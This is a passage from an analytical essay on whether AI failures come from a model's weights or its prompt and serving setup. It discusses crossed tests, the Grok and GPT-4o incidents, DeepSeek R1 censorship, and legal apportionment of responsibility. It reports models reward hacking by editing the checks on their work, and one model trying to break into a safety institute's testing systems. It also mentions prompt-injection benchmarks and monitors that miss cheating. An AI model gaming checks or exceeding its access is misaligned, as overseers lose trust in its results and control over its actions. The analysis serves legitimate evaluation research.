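The shop needs to rerun its own model with the line to learn whether the original leak was a fluke, and without the line to learn whether the line mattered. It also needs to give the line to the rival's model to learn whether its choice of model mattered, because any model might leak that often when told to answer in full.

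The shop needs to test the rival's model without the line to work out what each change does by itself, though this combination is the easiest to leave out because nothing went wrong there. It leaks in 0.5% of runs. Switching to the shop's model alone adds 1.5 percentage points, and so does adding the line alone. If the two effects simply added up, the shop's model with the line would leak in 3.5% of runs. It leaks in 8%, so the interaction is 4.5 points. If the rival's model had leaked in 2% of runs without the line, neither change would have had an effect alone, and the interaction would have been 6 points.

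The size of an interaction also depends on how one expects risks to combine. Here each change multiplies the rate by four, and 0.5 × 4 × 4 is 8, so someone who expects risks to multiply would find no interaction.

Because chatbots sample at random, the number of runs matters. With 100 runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error on the 4.5-point interaction is about 6.7 points either way, so the true interaction could easily be zero. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin falls to about 2.1 points.

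### Grok and GPT-4o

xAI's published account of the Grok incident covers the same weights with and without the appended instructions, but not other weights with them. xAI also told users that it had "refactored the entire system" after deleting the old code, as Engadget reported. The live bot's better behaviour afterwards could therefore reflect more than the missing lines, which makes the ablations the better evidence that the instructions mattered.

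OpenAI accidentally came closer to a crossed test in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day.

The new weights came from several training changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. So the training changes probably also interacted with each other.

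Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. It did not publish a figure for how much the prompt edit reduced the harm before the weights were restored.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the system prompt. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote". The prompt that OpenAI replaced had told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI's full account, published on 2 May, attributed the failure mainly to training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

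Testing the old weights with the prompt that McLaughlin blamed would help to decide between these explanations. If ChatGPT was already using that prompt before 24 April, a very large number of users had in effect run this test, and the old weights had passed. If the prompt arrived with the update, as his wording suggests, the public record does not include such a test. The success of the edit doesn't show which explanation is right, because an instruction not to flatter could counteract a fault in the weights just as well as one in the earlier prompt.

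The replaced line closely resembles the instruction in Grok's prompt to reflect the tone of a post, yet Grok praised Hitler while the other chatbot flattered people. The weights may not explain this difference, because Grok was replying in public threads, some of them full of extremists, while the other chatbot was mostly talking to people in private. The rest of their prompts differed too.

Before the launch, OpenAI compared the old and new weights by giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The comparison measured approval, which flattery can raise, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked flattery. Running all four combinations would not have revealed the problem if the company had counted only thumbs-up ratings.

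### Faults in the serving code

Answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same. After users began to complain about Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025, the company found three bugs in the software that runs them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each one.

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. It is unclear from the postmortem whether those servers held exactly the same weights, so this example separates the configuration from the model slightly less cleanly than the other two.

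The second came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to a question in English might contain Thai characters. The problem affected three models (Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) on the faulty servers, but it did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Switching servers would have prevented the failure, but switching among those three models would not have. If those models are the realistic alternatives, this does not meet the definition of a joint failure. "The product failed and the model did not" is a straightforward causal claim in this case, which counts against the radical version of the incoherence claim.

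The third bug was older. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes discarded the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, so the choice of model may have mattered. That could be because models differ in size and in how the servers divide them among chips, and not necessarily because of anything they learned in training.

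The weights still affected how much damage the bugs did. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that recovered less well might have done more harm, but engineers might also have noticed the problem sooner.

### DeepSeek R1's refusals

Outsiders can run R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without the company's software because DeepSeek published the model's weights. This is rarely possible with other companies' models. When R1 appeared, many users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that these refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently, and attributed the difference to the system around the model.

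In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found censorship in R1's published weights. They collected questions about politically sensitive Chinese topics, removed those that any of three other models treated as harmful, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's score of 100% on these questions means little, because they were chosen for being censored. The researchers also had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics.

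They then gave the 10,030 questions to other models. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which had contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from another Chinese company, Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had *distilled* from R1, by training them on R1's outputs, censored between 0.15% and 0.30%.

These results suggest two ways people could have got the impression that CSET reported. Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were outright refusals. The rest were stock statements of the Chinese government's position, which a person looking for refusals might count as answers. Some people may also have run a distilled model and called it R1, because the full model, with nearly 700 billion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary computer.

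An informal test shows how easily the weights can change without anyone controlling for it. In Interconnected's *Was Zuck right about Chinese AI models*, a blogger asked DeepSeek about the events of 1989 and about Xi Jinping in three places. A copy on a laptop answered both questions and DeepSeek's website refused both, so the blogger concluded that the censorship happened in the cloud. But the laptop ran an older model, DeepSeek-V2, and the blogger does not identify the versions in the other two places. A copy hosted by Nebius, a separate cloud company, also refused the question about 1989, and a filter on DeepSeek's own servers would not easily explain that refusal.

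CSET was right that the surrounding system matters. Naseh and colleagues found that the official chatbots blocked many questions that the downloaded models answered. The difference was especially clear for QwQ-32B, which was almost uncensored when they ran it locally and much stricter on its official website. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite R1's replies. Lin's conclusion that R1's censorship lies partly in the weights and partly in those filters fits the evidence better than CSET's account.

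If R1's weights and the app's filter would each block a question on their own, the censorship is overdetermined. Changing only one of them would then seem to make no difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that it plays no part. A crossed design avoids that mistake because it includes the case where neither one censors.

R1 also illustrates how hard it can be to separate the weights from the configuration. The American company Perplexity retrained a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to remove the censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that the retrained model resisted censorship at its original precision, but that some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position returned in a *quantized* copy, which stores the same numbers less precisely. They also found censorship in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter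 model, so the low rates for distilled models may depend on the test used. Deployers quantize models to save memory and money, without any further training. An engineer planning a crossed test would have to decide whether the quantized copy is a second set of weights or the same weights under a second configuration, and could defend either choice.

Anyone can at least make these comparisons with R1, because its weights are public. Lin points out that when a model's weights are secret, outsiders cannot tell which behaviour comes from the weights and which from external filters.

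### Crossing models with agent software

Developers of agent software often wrap a model in a *scaffold*, code that calls the model several times and combines the results. The most thorough crossed experiment so far, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored runs in total. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusing harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

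On average across all the models and benchmarks, two of the scaffolds lowered the safety scores by 0.8 percentage points each, and the third, map-reduce, lowered them by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task into pieces, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the answers.

The scaffold's effect also varied greatly between models, which these averages don't show. On the same sycophancy benchmark questions, map-reduce made Anthropic's Opus 4.6 more sycophantic, lowering its score by 16.8 points, and made Meta's Llama 4 less sycophantic, raising its score by 18.8 points. An average over those two models alone would show a gain of one point and suggest that the scaffold hardly matters. Anyone who wants to know its effect on a third model has to test that model.

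Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The choice of scaffold can still matter to a company, because a scaffold that helps some models and harms others can have little effect on average.

It is less clear that the models' safety really changed. The benchmark questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a task, so the models were answering open questions in the separate calls. In a related experiment, Gringras found that turning multiple-choice questions into open ones changed most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, with the largest change on sycophancy. Some of that change came from scoring the two formats differently. The 35.6-point gap between Opus and Llama therefore shows that the two models responded very differently to the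 same software, but it is weaker evidence about how either would treat real users. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing system, which might have affected its results, though the overall fall under map-reduce remained when he left Opus out.

### Testing many models on the same tasks

Most public comparisons vary the model and keep the tasks the same. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a self-funded public tracker of AI risks. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, where an AI agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates over the same 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and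 xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

Since every model faced the same scenarios, differences in how tempting the tasks were cannot explain the nearly eightyfold gap. This is strong evidence that the choice of model makes a large difference to cheating. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the weights cause the difference, because testing a closed model through its developer's service also tests any filters, hidden instructions and default settings that come with it.

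Running every model in the same agent software, or scaffold, narrows down the possible causes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with many models, giving them programming problems that they could pass dishonestly, for example by editing the files that check their work. Differences between scaffolds therefore can't explain the differences between models. But a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others, as Gringras's results suggest, so the ranking could change with a different one.

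Fixed scenarios also can't show how much each model would cheat under different instructions. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. If that line stopped most of the cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no effect on Grok 4.7, a company choosing between them would want to know. Running every scenario with and without the line would make this a crossed comparison, which would measure the line's effect on each model.

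The ranking also depends on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from Mazeika's own benchmark, CheatBench. Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI models tested must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, although OpenAI had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's scenarios. The two groups may have tested different versions, and they did not count exactly the same behaviour. On another Gray Swan benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in text that the AI reads, two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best.

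Gray Swan's report also attributes much of this behaviour to training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* relays the explanation that training can reward a model for passing a check even when it has skipped the work. This is plausible, but comparing finished models doesn't test it. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without such rewards, and run both versions through the scenarios.

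Britain's AI Safety Institute likewise concluded that training techniques, as well as capability, affect how often models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. In the most serious case, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The testers had misconfigured the task, which made it impossible to solve. This looks like a joint failure, since a solvable task might not have led to the attempt and another model might have given up. To check, the institute could give the broken task to the other four models and a repaired version to all five.

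### Replaying a failure

After an incident, investigators usually have a log of one combination of weights and configuration. They can test some other combinations by *replay*, running the failed task again with one factor changed. They first rerun it with nothing changed to see how often the failure recurs. Then they swap the weights or delete a line from the prompt and see whether the rate falls. Du and Chen's auditing system applies this method to the messages that AI agents send one another.

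An agent may take hundreds of steps before anything visibly goes wrong. Investigators can keep the log up to a suspicious step, change that step and let the agent continue. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one planning error led to four visible defects. Replaying the run with a corrected plan can show whether the defects were separate faults or symptoms of the same one. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system, which is a good reason to replay a failure before retraining the model.

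Replay works badly when the conditions of the original run are hard to restore. The third Claude bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. When an agent uses the internet, investigators can save the web pages it read, but if they change a step in the replay, the agent may request pages that nobody saved.

Swapping the weights partway through a log also differs from swapping them at the start, because the new model has to continue a conversation that another model wrote. It may go along with a bad plan that it would never have made itself. If it fails too, investigators could wrongly conclude that the choice of model made no difference. They need to replay from the beginning to learn what the new model would have done by itself.

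Evaluators are also starting to use AI to read the logs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face. It delegated much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". NIST, the American standards agency, used an AI tool to search transcripts for cheating, had people check every case the tool reported, and warned that the tool could have missed others. The Decoder reports the same limitation for the British institute's monitor, so the true cheating rates in that institute's tests may be higher.

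These tools mostly look for bad behaviour, which is easier than working out whether the weights, the prompt or a tool caused it. Du and Chen could measure the accuracy of attribution because they planted the faults themselves, and even then a language model acting as judge had more than three times the error of their own system. That result doesn't show how well either method would do on a thousand transcripts of a real attack, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jarmak recommends keeping people in control of assigning causes.

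An automated investigator's measured accuracy on joint failures also depends on which answers the test counts as correct. If the test accepts only a single cause, it will mark the investigator wrong for naming both the weights and the prompt, even when a crossed experiment has shown that the failure needed both.

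## Can responsibility be divided into shares?

Suppose a shop's chatbot overcharges 500 customers. In 100 cases the model got the arithmetic wrong, and in the other 400 the prompt contained an old price list. A correct price list would not have fixed the arithmetic, and any other model would have repeated the old prices. We can reasonably say that the model caused 20% of the overcharging and the configuration 80%. Kaiserman (2016) notes in *Cause and Context* that causing a larger part of an effect is one ordinary way of being "more of a cause" of it.

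A joint failure does not divide into shares. When an address leaks because of both the weights and the prompt, no part of the leak is due to the weights alone. A shop and its supplier may still want percentages, if only to settle who pays. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can't provide these percentages, because both factors get the full degree of 1.

### Forces and plants

Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this by calculating the gravitational force with Newton's law and the electrical force with Coulomb's law, then adding them. If gravity pulls the particle with three units of force and electricity pulls it the same way with one, gravity contributes three quarters of the total. We get the same answer if we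 ask what difference each force makes, because the total would fall by three units without gravity and by one without electricity. Neither method requires comparing the particle with other particles.

Sober contrasts this with genes and environment. A plant grows tall because of its genes and its fertiliser, but no law specifies how many centimetres the genes supply by themselves, and genes produce no growth without an environment. We therefore cannot say how much each contributed, only how much difference each made relative to a population of alternatives. In the same soil, another breed might have been 5 centimetres shorter, and a third breed 50. Sober traces the problem to the lack of a common unit. Forces are all measured in the same units, but we have no way to tell whether a change of breed is bigger than a change of fertiliser.

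Weights and configuration, like genes and fertiliser, have no common unit, and neither weights nor configuration can produce a reply without the other.

The biologist Richard Lewontin, whose criticism of heritability figures appeared in the discussion of triggers, had made a similar point in 1974. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, he imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to measure their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. He held that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign them quantities. The overcharged customers are like the first case, and the leaked address is like the second.

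### Shares of variation

Scientists often respond by asking how much of the variation in height across a field of plants is associated with differences in their genes, rather than how much of one plant's height came from its genes. The standard technique for this is the *analysis of variance*, which measures how widely results spread around their average and divides that spread between the factors and their interaction.

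An invented example illustrates Lewontin's objection to this. A shop's chatbot has started promising refunds that the shop does not owe. Engineers suspect both the model and a new prompt, so they run a crossed test, trying the current model and a rival's with both the new prompt and the old one.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | 0.1% | 1% |
| Shop's model | 0.5% | 8% |

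Suppose several hundred shops each use one of these two models with one of these two prompts. The share of the variation in their failure rates that is associated with the model depends on how many shops use each model.

| Mix of shops | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half use each model, half use each prompt | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Half use each model, 95% use the new prompt | 89% | 7% | 4% |
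| 95% use the shop's model, half use each prompt | 5% | 92% | 4% |

The four failure rates are the same in every row. If nearly all shops have the new prompt, prompts vary too little to explain much, so the model appears to matter most. Lewontin called the analysis of variance a *local* analysis because its result depends on the population that happens to exist.

The last column is just as misleading. The interaction accounts for 6.6 points of the 8% failure rate, yet in two rows it accounts for only 4% of the variation. Lewontin warned that an analysis over a narrow range of conditions usually underestimates interaction, and that people then cite the small figure as evidence that the factors' effects are additive.

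He also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the first row, the standard deviation of the failure rates (roughly, a typical distance from the average) is 3.2 points. If every shop adopted the new prompt, the standard deviation would rise to 3.5 points, because the two models differ most under that prompt. Someone who read "42% due to the prompt" as a forecast of the effect of standardising the prompt would wrongly expect the variation to fall.

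Lewontin allowed an exception when the effects of genes and environment simply add, because the difference between two breeds is then the same in every environment and the mix of environments cannot distort it. The effects of model and prompt are far from additive here, since the two models differ by 0.4 points under the old prompt and by 7 under the new one. Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, but this figure also depends on the models and benchmarks tested and could be quite different for another set.

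### From necessity to shares

Investigators usually want to know about a failure that has already happened. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both were present. It expresses the but-for test as a number. In the invented figures used earlier, the probability of necessity was 49 in 50, because that share of Grok's extremist replies would not have occurred without the three lines.

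For the refunds, using the rival's model with the new prompt reduces failures from 8% to 1%. If swapping the model never causes a new failure, it prevents seven in every eight, so the probability of necessity for the weights is 87.5%. Going back to the old prompt reduces failures from 8% to 0.5%, which gives 93.75% for the prompt. The two figures add up to 181.25% because most of the failures needed both factors and are counted in both.

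In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%. Their example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. They sort such workers into *causal types*, according to what would have happened to each one with both exposures, with either one alone, and with neither. For example, some workers would get cancer only with both exposures, and others whenever they smoked. Nobody can observe a worker's type, because each worker's outcome is seen under only one of these combinations.

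The method makes three main assumptions:

- There is no *confounding*, meaning that people with different exposures do not also differ in other ways that affect their risk.
- Neither exposure ever protects anyone from cancer.
- Responsibility belongs only to the exposures that were active in a given type, and two active exposures split it equally.

The same types apply to conversations with the shop's chatbot. A crossed test deals with the first assumption if the engineers run the same messages through all four combinations. The table shows how the types would divide the failures that occur with the shop's model and the new prompt.

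| Type of conversation | Proportion of failures | Weights' share | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only with both | 82.5% to 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Fails whenever the shop's model is running | 0% to 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Fails whenever the new prompt is present | 6.25% to 11.25% | 0% | 100% |
| Fails with either | 0% to 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Fails regardless | 1.25% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the proportions are ranges because the four failure rates do not show how many of the conversations that fail with the shop's model and the old prompt also fail with the rival's model and the new prompt. However, this uncertainty cancels out when we average the shares. The weights get 46.25% whether the overlap is as small as possible (all of 5% plus half of 82.5%) or as large as possible (half of 87.5% plus half of 5%).

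Luo and colleagues prove that this always happens under their assumptions, and that the share of the weights is

(r<sub>both</sub> + r<sub>weights</sub> − r<sub>prompt</sub> − r<sub>neither</sub>) / (2 × r<sub>both</sub>),

where each r is the failure rate with the factors named. For the prompt, r<sub>weights</sub> and r<sub>prompt</sub> change places. The refunds give

(8 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.1) / 16 = 46.25% for the weights, and

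(8 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 16 = 52.5% for the prompt.

The remaining 1.25% goes to the background, because those conversations would have failed anyway.

In the Norwegian data that Luo and colleagues use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Smoking therefore gets 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57% and the background 2.66%.

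These shares are averages over types, so they partly reflect uncertainty about which type a given case belongs to. Engineers can often reduce that uncertainty because a conversation, unlike a worker's life, can be rerun. Suppose they replay a failed conversation at temperature zero and find that it goes wrong only with both the shop's model and the new prompt. They then know that the failure is joint, and its shares become 50% and 50%, whatever the four rates were. The method assumes this equal split for every joint failure, so it can't measure how much was due to the model in the case where people most want to know.

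### A more fragile rival

The shares also depend on which model the shop chose for comparison. Suppose the engineers had used a second rival's model. Like the first rival's, it promises refunds that customers aren't owed in 0.1% of conversations under the old prompt, but it does so in 6% under the new one.

| Comparison model | Its failure rate under the new prompt | Necessity of the weights | Necessity of the prompt | Weights' share | Prompt's share |
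|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rival | 1% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 46.25% | 52.5% |
| Second rival | 6% | 25% | 93.75% | 15% | 83.75% |

The weights' share falls from 46.25% to 15%, although nothing about the failing product has changed, including its weights, its prompt, its customers and what they were promised.

Luo and colleagues report a similar shift when they raise the risk from asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4%, leaving the other risks unchanged. Smoking's share drops to 14.86% and that of asbestos rises to 82.48%. But their change is to how asbestos affects people who don't smoke, which is a fact about human bodies. "Without smoking" also has an obvious meaning, whereas a chatbot without weights does nothing, so someone always has to choose another model for the comparison. The prompt poses a milder problem, since "without the new prompt" could mean with the old prompt or with none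 at all.

The assumption that neither factor ever protects against failure is also harder to accept for the second rival. For the 25% figure to be right, every conversation that goes wrong with the second rival's model must also go wrong with the shop's. The rates are in the right order, which Luo and colleagues treat as empirical support for the assumption, but two models can fail at similar rates in quite different conversations. If the two models' failures were unrelated under the new prompt, the rival's model would have avoided 94% of the shop's failures, not 25%. It would also have failed in some conversations that the shop's model handled well, so its overall failure rate would still be 6%.

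In that case, a customer with a broken promise could truthfully say that another model would almost certainly not have made it, and the shop could truthfully reply that switching models would have reduced the total number of such promises by only a quarter. The shop can't tell from the four rates which situation it is in, but it could find out by replaying the failed conversations with the second rival's model.

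### Shares relative to a comparison

One response is that a measure can depend on a comparison and still be objective once the comparison is fixed. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, defines the strength of a cause as the actual level of the effect minus the level it would have had under a chosen alternative, with everything else unchanged. He accepts that the choice of alternative changes which cause looks large, and he uses this to explain why people blame a fire on a gas leak and not on oxygen.

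On this definition, the strength of the shop's weights is 7 points compared with the first rival's model and 2 points compared with the second's. Both figures are correct. If the second rival's model was the only other one the shop could afford, the 2 points measure the effect of its choice of supplier. If a regulator wants to know whether the model was worse than a good model would have been, the 7 points are more relevant. The shop and the regulator could agree on every test result, give different figures, and both be right, as long as each says which model it is comparing against.

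Northcott's measure also partly avoids the need for a common unit. It expresses both strengths in units of the effect, here percentage points of failure, so nobody has to compare the model's weights with the prompt's text. But Sober's worry returns when someone chooses the alternative to each cause. If they compare the shop's model with a completely different one, and its prompt with a version that lacks a single sentence, the model may get a larger strength only because the first change is more drastic. The definition doesn't specify when two changes are equally drastic.

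The strengths are not shares, either. The weights have a strength of 7 points compared with the first rival, and the prompt has a strength of 7.5 points compared with the old prompt. Together these exceed the 8% they are meant to explain. Northcott's defence therefore supports statements such as "this model made a difference of 7 points", but not "the model was 46% responsible".

Kaiserman defends shares by arguing that causing is all-or-nothing but contributing to a causing is a matter of degree. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she contributed more to the surrounding if she has longer arms. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may cause a crash together, and one may contribute more than the other even though the crash can't be divided into a part caused by each.

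To measure this, Kaiserman takes the probability of the effect given each cause, letting the other causes vary as they normally would in the context. He then divides each probability by their sum to get that cause's share. In his main example, a committee votes unanimously to keep some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and each of the other three members has one. If each member is otherwise equally likely to vote either way, the motion passes with probability 0.875 given the chair's support and 0.625 given an ordinary member's. The chair and one ordinary member are enough for a majority, and within that pair the chair's share is 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or about 58%.

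This measure can give unequal shares even when a failure is known to be joint. Suppose an address leaks whenever leaky weights run with a customer record in the prompt, and never otherwise. In the relevant population, 95% of shops use such weights and 5% put records in their prompts, and the two are independent. The probability of a leak is then 5% given the weights and 95% given the record, so the measure assigns 5% of the responsibility to the weights and 95% to the record. If leaky weights were rare and records common, the shares would be reversed.

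Kaiserman's method gives the larger share to the rarer factor, which people also tend to name as the cause of a joint failure. His shares may therefore capture what people mean when they say a leak was "mostly the prompt's fault". But the shares depend on the population again, as Sober said any answer would have to. For the same leak, Luo and colleagues' method gives each cause 50%, and so does a measure by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, which counts how many of the sufficient combinations each cause belongs to. Kaiserman objects that their measure always treats the causes as equal when there is only one such combination, but anyone who thinks the causes of a joint failure are equal will see that as a merit.

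### Why split equally?

The equal split also comes from game theory. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, divides what a team achieves among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining.

In the refund case, the two factors can be added in either order. Adding the shop's model first raises the failure rate by 0.4 points, from 0.1% to 0.5%. Adding it after the new prompt raises the rate by 7 points, from 1% to 8%. The average is 3.7 points. The prompt adds 0.9 points if it comes first and 7.5 if it comes second, an average of 4.2. Dividing these averages by 8 gives 46.25% for the model and 52.5% for the prompt, as before. The two methods agree because averaging also assigns each factor its separate effect plus half of the 6.6 points that appear only when both are present.

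The usual argument for an equal split is symmetry. When a failure needs both factors, removing either one prevents it, so any reason for an unequal split must come from outside that failure. Luo and colleagues likewise defend their rule as symmetrical and fair. Symmetry is a good reason not to favour either side without grounds, and it suits courts, which may have to divide a fixed sum among defendants. But it doesn't show that the weights caused half of the failure.

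People may also have grounds for an unequal split. Luo and colleagues try one rule for cases where an employer's negligence with asbestos seems more blameworthy than a worker's smoking. In the Norwegian data, it assigns asbestos 56.19% to 57.41% of the responsibility. A rule that weights smoking more heavily assigns smoking 61.15% to 62.37%. A third rule assigns a large part to the worker's own vulnerability and about 30% to each exposure. Luo and colleagues say choosing among these rules is beyond the scope of their paper. But anyone who uses the formula has to choose one, and two of the rules build a judgement about blame into what looks like a causal measurement.

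The shares that symmetry produces also depend on how the factors are counted. Suppose a leak needed the weights, a customer record in the prompt and a missing filter. An equal split gives each a third, so the model gets 33% and the configuration 67%. If the shop's lawyer lists the model's original training and its later fine-tuning as separate factors, there are four, and the model's total rises to 50%. The supplier's lawyer can lower it again by dividing the prompt into several factors. Kaiserman acknowledges that his shares have the same feature, because holding fewer facts fixed as background leaves more causes to divide the contribution among.

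In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) concludes that no single division is correct. He argues that a reasonable method must credit each cause with its individual effect but may split the joint effect in any way. The Shapley value is one such split, and he notes that it has many variants. Some methods fail even this loose test. For example, advertisers often credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer saw, which can reward an advertisement that had no effect. An investigator who blames whichever component acted last before a failure makes the same mistake.

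Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest shares that any reasonable method could give. For the refunds, with the first rival as the comparison, the weights' share ranges from 5% to 87.5% and the prompt's from 11.25% to 93.75%. The upper limits are the probabilities of necessity, because a factor's share is largest when it takes the whole interaction. These ranges are too wide to show much about which factor was more responsible, but they do show how much of the precision in "46.25%" comes from the decision to split the interaction equally. The ranges avoid that arbitrary split but still depend on the choice of comparison. With the second rival, they shrink to between 5% and 25% for the weights and between 73.75% and 93.75% for the prompt.

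Weitze also advises against using shares to make decisions when the decision problem can be solved directly. The shop's engineers can see from the first table that restoring the old prompt would cut failures from 8% to 0.5%, switching to the first rival's model would cut them to 1%, and doing both would cut them to 0.1%. Either change alone would fix most of the problem, but shares of 46.25% and 52.5% might suggest that each would fix only about half.

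## How does the law choose among joint causes?

A court has to decide who bears the loss from a joint failure. Suppose the stranger who obtained a customer's address from the shop's chatbot goes to her home and attacks her. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000. She sues both the shop and the model's developer. The developer blames the shop's prompt, the shop blames the model, and both blame the stranger.

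English and American courts usually handle such a case in two stages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. They first establish *cause in fact*, normally using the but-for test, which the weights, the prompt and the attack all pass. They then use *proximate cause* to decide which of the factual causes can carry liability. In the English case of *Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman, who then refused medical treatment for religious reasons, knowing that she would die without it. Both the stabbing and the refusal were but-for causes of her death, but the court held that her refusal did not excuse him.

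Courts have never settled on one test of proximate cause. Three common tests give different answers about the attack:

- *Foreseeability* asks whether the defendant could have foreseen that its conduct would cause the harm. A shop can foresee that a stranger who obtains a home address may misuse it, so the shop is probably liable.
- *Harm within the risk* asks whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct wrongful. If someone carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin, and it cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death, his death falls outside the risk, because the danger was an explosion. Giving out addresses is careless partly because of what strangers may do with them, so the attack falls within the risk.
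- *Direct cause* asks whether a free and deliberate act, or an extraordinary natural event, came between the conduct and the harm. The attack was such an act, so the shop and the developer may both escape.

The harm-within-the-risk test can also distinguish between the two companies. Suppose the developer's only carelessness was to skip a test for bad medical advice. Its weights would still be a but-for cause of the leak, but a leaked address is not the kind of harm that made skipping that test careless. Only the shop's carelessness with customer records would count toward liability. The law can choose between the companies here based on what each did wrong, without ranking the weights against the prompt.

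### Fact or policy?

Lawyers have argued for a century about whether proximate cause is about causation. On one view, sometimes called causal minimalism, the only causal question is whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, and the rest is policy. Henry Edgerton argued in 1924 that judges weigh factors such as deterrence against the unfairness of surprising a defendant with liability, then state the result in causal terms. Wex Malone went further in 1956, holding that calling something "the cause" of a harm was just another way of holding someone responsible for it.

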